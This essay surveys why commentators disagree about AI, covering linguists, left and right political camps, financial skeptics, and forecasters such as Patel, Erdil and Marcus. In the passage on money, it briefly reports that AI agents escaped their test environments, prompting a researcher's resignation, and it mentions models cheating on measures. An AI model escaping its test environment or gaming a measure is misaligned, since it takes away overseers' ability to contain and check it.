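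Even the computer scientists who built the field disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. LeCun thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and left Meta to start a company that is trying another approach. He is therefore skeptical of today's products but enthusiastic about AI, as is Gary Marcus in his way. STABL's vertical axis doesn't distinguish between these two attitudes. Narayanan's position is different again, because his forecast of slow change doesn't depend on language models failing.

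The linguists Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender both deny that chatbots understand language, but for different reasons. Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that the human mind works out a grammar from very little data, while a language model needs vast amounts and could learn languages that humans could not learn as easily as human ones. Bender objects that text alone gives a model no contact with the things words refer to.

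In two *New Yorker* essays published a few months apart in 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web, and then AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which executives can hire to take the blame for cutting jobs. Better models have weakened the first comparison but not the second.

### Populists and investors on the right

Kagan-Kans thinks nearly everyone on the American right agrees that AI is real. They disagree about whether to restrain the companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) says the order made Trump's party decide where it stood. The order was risky to defend, since more than 70 percent of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted both state and federal regulators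 involved.

The American right is split over AI between allies of the tech billionaires and populists. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, quotes Axios on Trump's "all-in alliance with tech billionaires". Investors such as David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya belong to this wing. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley speak for the populists. Hawley warned at a conservative conference in 2025 that AI threatens working people, and Bracy says Bannon made the most compelling case for regulation she has heard.

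### An alliance of opposites

Bracy met some of these people in New Orleans at a Future of Life Institute meeting, which the institute described as running from "Bernie to Bannon". The attendees included progressive organizers, conservative influencers, religious leaders and parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots. In two days they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules.

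Marcus has also called for regulation, arguing in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that safety shouldn't be left to the companies. A week later he warned that AI would cost lives, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He mostly fears that people will trust systems that don't work properly. Christiano fears systems that are too capable, and wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

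Both kinds of critic can support outside testing, since neither trusts a company to judge its own product. They will find it harder to agree on a ban on superintelligence, because those who think superintelligence is a fantasy may see a ban as free publicity for the labs. There is also hostility between the two groups. Bracy complains that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us", meaning progressives.

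### Why do they disagree?

#### Different questions

Some apparent opponents are answering different questions. When Jon Bateman interviewed Zitron, he distinguished critics who think language models are a technical dead end from those who think the finances don't work. He asked whether one has to believe both. Zitron said people could have hopes for the technology, but the finances would override them. Merchant opposes many uses of AI, but told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call it useless.

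This explanation accounts for many of the disagreements, but in some cases people make conflicting claims about the same thing. For example, Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as fantasy, and they could not both be right.

#### Using the tools

A reader named Jim told Patel that he used AI at work all the time and wasn't seeing what Patel described, and guessed that Patel didn't have that kind of job. Patel answered that he uses AI every day. People on the other side use it too. Zitron says he has used it "a great deal", and Doctorow runs models on his laptop. According to a survey that Kagan-Kans cites, 44 percent of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. That gap could mean that using AI improves people's opinion of it, but it could equally mean that people who dislike AI avoid it. Experience can also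 mislead people, as it did the developers in METR's first trial.

Access to the newest models probably matters more, since lab employees see systems that the public can't use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kagan-Kans that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they need its computing power. The academics who remain are more skeptical on average, and peer review is so slow that their papers often describe old models. People who trust universities more than companies will therefore hear mostly from skeptics. This account is plausible and comes from informed observers, but they give no figures for how many researchers moved.

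#### Winning an audience

Strong opinions can attract attention. A post that said ChatGPT just "autocompletes sentences" got more than 70,000 likes, and Matt Shumer's essay got tens of millions of views. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, whose views are fairly moderate, said in 2025 that he would post less on the social network Bluesky because talking about AI there was "really fraught".

Nobody has compared these striking examples with a fair sample of moderate posts. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also found many readers, and Thompson calls it one of the best things he has read about AI.

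#### Money

Karpathy thinks the need to raise funds has pushed AI leaders into making unrealistic promises. According to Aftermath, a website about video games and the internet, Merchant suspects that most of the public conversation about AI serves as advertising. Skeptics can have something to sell too. Zitron, for example, charges for part of his newsletter.

Still, a person's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but wants a pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after AI agents escaped from their test environments, and insisted that colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind, yet expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI.

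#### Political identity

Political identity probably has some influence on views of AI, since the left-wing magazines that Kagan-Kans quotes sound so alike. However, it can't explain why Sanders and Bannon make similar demands, or why *Jacobin*'s writers disagree with each other. Some of the left's distrust comes from experience. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had damaged its credibility by spending the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies.

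#### Older theories of mind and technology

Many participants formed their main ideas long before ChatGPT. Marcus's argument about neural networks dates from 1998, and Chomsky's theory of grammar is decades older. Bender regards her argument about meaning as true "in principle", so no improvement in a model's answers could change her mind.

People with other assumptions reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of conversation. Costello (2026) reports in *Beyond the Hype* that the biologist Richard Dawkins talked to Claude for three days in May, nicknamed it Claudia and decided that it was conscious. Dawkins judged by what the model said, which is the evidence Bender rules out. The theories people already held best explain why some of them hardly change their views. Those theories explain little about the financial dispute, where the participants argue mostly from company accounts.

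### Who has changed their mind?

Dwarkesh Patel's views on AI have changed considerably. In 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast there was a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. By June 2026 he thought progress in mathematics showed what would happen in other fields, according to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (2026). In an essay on November 13 he predicted superintelligence by 2030.

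Patel still thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos. His argument is about what happens next:

1. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics.
2. AI research also has results that are easy to check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game.
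3. AI will therefore become very good at AI research.
4. Advances in AI research tend to improve models at many tasks, so a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't cheat on and finding the data for it. Patel replied with a study he had done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They found that since 2019, better training data had contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which AI could learn to do. Patel's reply addresses Wu's point about data well, but her point about cheating less well, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

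Erdil still expects a longer wait, but his forecast seems to have moved too. A 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which implies the mid-2050s. In November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. The two measures may not be quite the same, but if they are close, his forecast is now about 15 years earlier.

Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

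Some people have become more skeptical. The Aftermath writer who cites Merchant moved sharply to the left, partly after being "burned by my own techno-optimism". Narayanan has become less skeptical, but his change is smaller. The summary of Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* says he believes AI's transformative impact is overstated, whereas STABL calls advanced AI transformative in its first thesis. The summary may not be in his words, and AI's impact can be both transformative and overstated, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

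Marcus has softened his position on mathematics and, slightly, on jobs. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he lists fraud, disinformation, surveillance and hacking among AI's harms, but says the effects on employment have been "more modest than some people expected". He has not changed his view of the industry's finances, and in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) he repeats his 2023 warning that rival labs with similar models would end up in price wars and struggle to make a profit.

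On November 16, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that it "sure looks like the bubble has finally popped". He noted that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its OpenAI deal "peak bubble". That was a good call about Oracle, but three days after the post, Anthropic held its record share sale.
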